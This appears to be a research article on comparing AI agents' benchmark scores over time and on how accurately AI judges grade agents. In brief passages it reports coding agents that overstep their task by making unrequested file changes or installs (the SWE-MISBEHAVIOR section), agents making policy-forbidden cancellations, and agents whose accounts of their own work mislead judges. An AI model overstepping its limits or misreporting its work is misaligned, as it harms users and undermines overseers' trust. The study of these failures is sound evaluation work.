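Suppose an agent scores 60% in March and, after an update, 55% on new tasks in June. Over the same two batches, an unchanged reference agent fell from 40% to 30%. This suggests that the June tasks were harder, so the updated agent's lower score may not mean it became worse.

Log-odds give a way to correct for this. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the agent's lead is the difference between the logarithms of the two agents' odds:

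March: ln(0.60 / 0.40) − ln(0.40 / 0.60) = 0.81

June: ln(0.55 / 0.45) − ln(0.30 / 0.70) = 1.05

On the harder tasks, the other agent's score fell from 60% to 55%, but its lead over the reference agent grew. The reference agent's log-odds fell by 0.44, and the same drop would have lowered the other agent's score to about 49%.

The calculation assumes that the reference agent is unchanged, including its prompt, tools and time limits. It also assumes that neither agent had seen the tasks. If the reference model was trained on the March tasks, part of its drop in June comes from facing tasks it hadn't seen, and the other agent gets credit for an improvement it didn't make.

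Another assumption is that harder tasks lower every agent's log-odds by the same amount. Broken tasks violate this assumption. If a quarter of the June tasks were impossible and nothing else had changed, the agents would score 45% and 30%, and the lead in log-odds would shrink to 0.65.

SWE-rebench provides a real test of this assumption. Between January and February 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 43.8% to 57.4% and Kimi K2.5 from 37.9% to 58.5%. The tasks were new, and the maintainers had also removed an 80-step limit and a worked demonstration from the prompt. In log-odds, Kimi K2 Thinking gained 0.55 and Kimi K2.5 gained 0.84. With Kimi K2 Thinking as the reference, Kimi K2.5 would appear to have improved by 0.29, more than the agent in the invented example, but the changed setup, the new tasks and chance are likelier causes.

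Chance is a serious problem with batches this small. SWE-rebench runs each model five times and reports a standard error of 0.66 points for the February leader, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 65.3%. That figure covers variation between runs but not the chance selection of the 57 bugs, which adds an error of around 6 points. If the four scores were independent, each batch would need about 1,200 tasks for the hypothetical gain of 0.24 to be twice its standard error. The real number would be somewhat lower because both agents attempt the same tasks, but still far above 57. Comparing agents within a single batch is much more reliable.

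Reference models also disappear. In the February table, 63 of 97 rows have no score, including those for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Maintainers can compensate by running the old reference and its replacement on the same batch of tasks. If they score 30% and 50%, the replacement is 0.85 ahead in log-odds, and maintainers can adjust later comparisons by that amount. Each replacement adds error to the adjustment. A model with downloadable weights is a better reference because its developer can't withdraw the copies. Testing new models on old tasks would avoid the problem, but it would bring back contamination.

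Scores are harder to compare over time when a benchmark uses live websites. Software tasks come with a frozen copy of the environment, so anyone can rerun an old batch, but once a shop redesigns its website, nobody can repeat a test on the old one. Testing two agents on the same day helps, though a redesign may still confuse one of them more than the other.

FutureEval compares AI systems with professional forecasters who answer every new set of questions. But the professionals' methods change, and an unusually unpredictable set would narrow the gap between them and the AI systems regardless of skill. Rescaling can also change published scores. *The Copier Line* reports that the superforecasters' adjusted score on ForecastBench had stayed the same since July 2024, yet their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the value used for rescaling had risen. Others can check for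 this if maintainers publish the raw results for each task.

### Which benchmarks are still running?

Wilson published FutureEval's summer results on December 1, 2026, so that benchmark is clearly active. The evidence for the others is older. Yehudai and colleagues cited BFCL as a live benchmark in July 2026, but that doesn't show that anyone is still adding to it. The SWE-bench-Live team planned monthly updates and had expanded the set to 1,565 tasks by June 2025, but that is too long ago to show whether the updates have continued.

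In May 2026, AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reported that SWE-rebench had added 110 tasks covering March, April and part of May. Its maintainers had switched from small monthly updates to larger batches. Using 110 tasks instead of 57 reduces the error from the choice of tasks by a little over a quarter, but it takes longer before a model released between batches can be tested on tasks newer than itself.

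## How accurately do AI judges grade agents?

New tasks help only if the results are graded correctly. A verifier is enough when the final state shows whether the agent succeeded and the task's author can specify every acceptable result in advance, as with a flight booking. A judge is necessary when many results would be acceptable, as with a travel plan, or when the agent's conduct matters as well as the outcome. Companies also use judges on real customer requests, because nobody has written down the correct outcomes.

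Some benchmarks combine program checks with an LLM judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents overstep the limits of their task. A program compares the files before and after each run to find unrequested changes and deletions. An LLM judge reads the logs to decide whether the agent altered its environment more than the task required, for instance by installing packages.

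### Reading the record or checking the result

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM judge as a function ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item to grade, C is accompanying material such as a rubric, and ŷ is the verdict. An agent judge works in steps. It chooses a check, records the result, decides from the results so far whether to continue, and bases its verdict on the findings.

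Suppose an agent has to save a spreadsheet of March expenses in a shared folder and reports that it did. If the log doesn't show whether the file was saved, an LLM judge has to guess, while an agent judge can open the folder and check. A simple verifier could also confirm that the file exists, but the agent judge can read it and decide whether it contains the right expenses, even if the layout is unfamiliar.

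The survey's definition of "agent judge" also covers judges that reconsider a verdict after reading another judge's findings, even if neither has looked at the environment.

Zhuge et al. introduced the idea in 2024 under the name Agent-as-a-Judge. The system's memory component is a cautionary example, according to You et al., because experiments that removed parts of the system suggested that memory added little and could carry errors forward.

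### Does active checking help?

You et al. compared five agentic judges with three non-agentic ones and found that the agentic judges were not consistently better. On the RM-Bench test, TIR-Judge, an agentic judge that can run code, scored 83.7, against 73.9 for the best non-agentic model. On JudgeBench, the best non-agentic model scored 67.7 and TIR-Judge 66.7, while the other four agentic judges scored only 45 to 52.

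All of these judges use small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and in both tests they choose the better of two written answers. They have no folder to open or database to query, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately AI judges grade an agent's trajectory.

In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in a life-simulation game, using 32 criteria for how characters should behave, such as following through on a household request. Three judges, all built on GPT-5.4-mini, could answer pass, fail or insufficient evidence. An LLM judge that read the log of a session matched human labels 33% of the time, and an agent judge that could search the log matched them 40% of the time. The third judge, which joined the game as a family member and provoked the situations it needed to see, reached 70%.

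Most of the improvement came from creating evidence. The two judges that worked from logs answered "insufficient evidence" in nearly half the cases, and these answers counted as misses. A quiet session may contain no argument or broken promise to assess. Searching the log did help find failures. The agent judge identified 46 of 144, compared with 12 for the LLM judge, but the agent judge recognized fewer of the passes. The experiment doesn't show how much a judge gains from inspecting a saved file or a database, which is more common in agent benchmarks.

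### Web agents graded by experts

The most extensive comparison of AI judges with human graders is *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), which covers web browsing. Agents based on four models attempted tasks from five benchmarks, producing 1,302 trajectories, and six experts on web agents labeled these as successes or failures. When two experts graded the same trajectory, they agreed 89.3% of the time, so the expert labels are somewhat uncertain.

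None of the 12 LLM judges reached 70% precision, so experts considered more than 30% of the trajectories each judge passed to be failures. In one case, a user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent found the right box, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. An agent's own account of its work can also mislead a judge. Giving a judge more material didn't necessarily help. A judge based on GPT-4o mini had lower precision when given both a screenshot and a text description of the final page than when given the screenshot alone.

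The benchmarks' own rule-based scoring had the opposite weakness. Its precision was 83.8%, but it recognized only 55.9% of the successes. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

Both methods also distorted comparisons between agents. The table shows the success rates, in percent, that Lù and colleagues reported for WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

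| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen2.5-VL scored higher under both the AI judge and the rules. Judging by the percentages, each agent attempted about 78 tasks, so Qwen2.5-VL's lead under the judge is two tasks and could be chance. But a judge that adds 19 points to one agent's score and 8 to another's can't show which of two close agents is better. These judges date from early 2025, and newer models do better on some kinds of grading.

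### Consistent and wrong

An AI judge's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini judge 2,160 conversations twice each, using transcripts that were shortened if long. The conversations covered 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench. The model repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time.

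Both figures can be true because, in the published counts, the judge passed about 96% of the conversations while the benchmark passed 53%. The judge's verdicts added very little compared with passing every conversation without reading it, which would give 100% self-agreement and 53% agreement with the benchmark.

The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague graded 120 of the conversations by hand. On whether the agent had handled the request correctly, the benchmark matched their final labels in an estimated 82% of cases and the judge in 58%. The benchmark wrongly passed some conversations and wrongly failed others, while nearly all of the judge's errors were wrong passes. The two graders had initially agreed on 84% of the conversations. On whether the agent had followed the airline's or shop's policy, they agreed on only 74%, even after a meeting to clarify the criteria.

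In 11 of these conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as canceling a reservation that didn't qualify. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, with or without the policy document. Without the document, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6 of the 11 and failed 11 of the 55 fully correct conversations. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes but failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations, so the document made it stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

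A simple program checked the same cases, looking only at whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. It failed 2 of the 55 correct conversations and caught all 11 forbidden changes, partly because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none. The program missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data, mostly because the agent made a change when one was due but got the details or timing wrong. It can cheaply supplement a judge if someone has specified which requests call for a change.

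### When nobody acts on the judge's findings

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 generated test conversations, but the automatic release check flagged none. In a smaller batch, the automatic checks caught 2 of 9 recurring problems.

The release check fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, doesn't reply or breaks a fixed rule. It doesn't use the judge's scores, so the zero does not measure the judge's accuracy. In one set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". Its scoring form had only two other categories, intent and personalization.

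Some of the suspected bugs may have been false alarms, so these counts don't measure the judge's accuracy either. They do show that a company can lose much of what a judge notices because of a poor scoring form and a missing connection, neither of which a stronger model would fix.

### Where judges do better

AI judges grade more accurately when they can see the evidence and the question is narrow. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 133 tasks in a simulated iPhone. GPT-5.4 Mini judged each run from the full trajectory, including the screenshots. On 128 trajectories, it agreed with human graders 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, and a judge that passed every run would score 0. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement.

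All 128 trajectories came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.6, so the validation can't show whether the judge treats other agents the same way. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that a judge with 89% agreement can still overstate or understate a score by up to 11 points. In the worst case, it could reverse the order of two agents up to 22 points apart. Opus 4.6 led Sonnet 4.6 by 5 points in the setting that gave both agents the most information. The validation doesn't establish that this lead is real, though it may well be.

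*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) broke 305 computer-use tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label every step. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly determined whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human. It was much worse at recognizing subgoals that were impossible in the environment, with a macro-F1 score of 61.9 against 91.6 for humans. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the feasible and infeasible cases. The judge labeled only 5.1% of the cases infeasible, while people labeled 15.3% infeasible.

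Judging the whole set with AI cost about $250, while the human labels took more than 5,000 hours. That makes an AI judge well worth using for narrow questions, such as whether a subgoal is complete.

### Correcting a judge's score

AI judges can respond to features unrelated to correctness, such as an answer's length or its position in a list. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 such biases and found that even strong models remain susceptible to several of them. Agents that differ in these features can receive different amounts of undeserved credit, which harms comparisons more than an error that affected every agent equally would.

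Suppose two agents each complete 50% of their tasks. The judge recognizes 90% of the successes of both, but it wrongly passes 20% of the first agent's failures and 40% of the second's. Their apparent scores are:

First agent: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 55%

Second agent: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 65%

Running more tasks would only make the false 10-point gap look more certain. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978, removes the error:

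p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here p is the true success rate and q is the share of tasks that the judge passes. Se, the sensitivity, is the share of real successes it passes, and Sp, the specificity, is the share of real failures it rejects. Specificity is 0.80 for the first agent and 0.60 for the second, so:

First agent: (0.55 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.70 = 50%

Second agent: (0.65 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.50 = 50%

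This correction works only if the evaluator measures error rates separately for each agent. If the evaluator instead uses the average specificity of 0.70 for both, the corrected scores are about 42% and 58%, and the false gap grows from 10 points to nearly 17. Error rates can also differ between kinds of output from the same agent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that allows for this.

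The formula also fails if the judge passes everything, because it becomes 0/0. Zhang, Wang and Lei make the same point about their release check, which flagged nothing and so gave no information about how many defects there were.

Measuring the error rates requires human labels, and these add uncertainty of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected score. If the judge has graded a very large number of tasks, it is approximately:

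[(1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se) / m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

People have labeled m₀ failures and m₁ successes. With 50 of each, the standard error is about 5 points for the first agent and 8 for the second. Averaging 100 randomly chosen human grades without the judge would give a standard error of 5 points, so using the judge makes the estimate for the second agent less precise.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays unbiased even when the labeled tasks contain a different share of successes from the full test, while other corrections may not. They also recommend labeling a small pilot sample first, then using the judge's error rates on that sample to decide how many successes and failures to label.

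### How many human labels can a judge save?

Other methods use the human labels more efficiently. Dorner and colleagues examined one that starts with the judge's average score and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labeled tasks. It then mixes the result with the plain human average, in whatever proportion gives the smallest variance. With unlimited judge verdicts, each human label becomes worth

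1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the example above, 100 labels would be worth about 198 for the first agent and 138 for the second.

By the main theorem, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides. The theorem assumes that each result is either right or wrong and that people label a random sample. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores.

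An example shows where the factor of two comes from. An agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, and the judge gets 10 verdicts wrong. At best, the judge catches all 10 failures and wrongly rejects 10 successes. Even then, half of the 20 results it rejects are successes, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the agent's failures and the judge's errors become rarer at the same rate, ρ² approaches 0.5 and the value of a label approaches 2.

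Without human labels, a judge that is weaker than the models it grades can rank them in reverse order. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and two models get those 80 right plus some of the rest, for totals of 85 and 95. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, so it gives the first model 95 and the second 85. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens when questions have two possible answers and the models are right wherever the judge is.

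In their experiments on knowledge questions and chat answers, savings rarely exceeded half, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Lee and colleagues later identified conditions in which a corrected judge score is more reliable than human labels alone. The two results are compatible because the theorem allows some saving in every case and limits it to half only when the judge is no more accurate than the model.

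For agents, the relevant comparison is between the judge's accuracy and the agent's success rate. Checking a result can be much easier than producing it, so on difficult tasks a judge may be right much more often than the agent succeeds. If a judge correctly grades 90% of both successes and failures, and the agent completes half its tasks, 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth about 278 human labels alone. If the agent completes 90% of its tasks, they are worth only 164.
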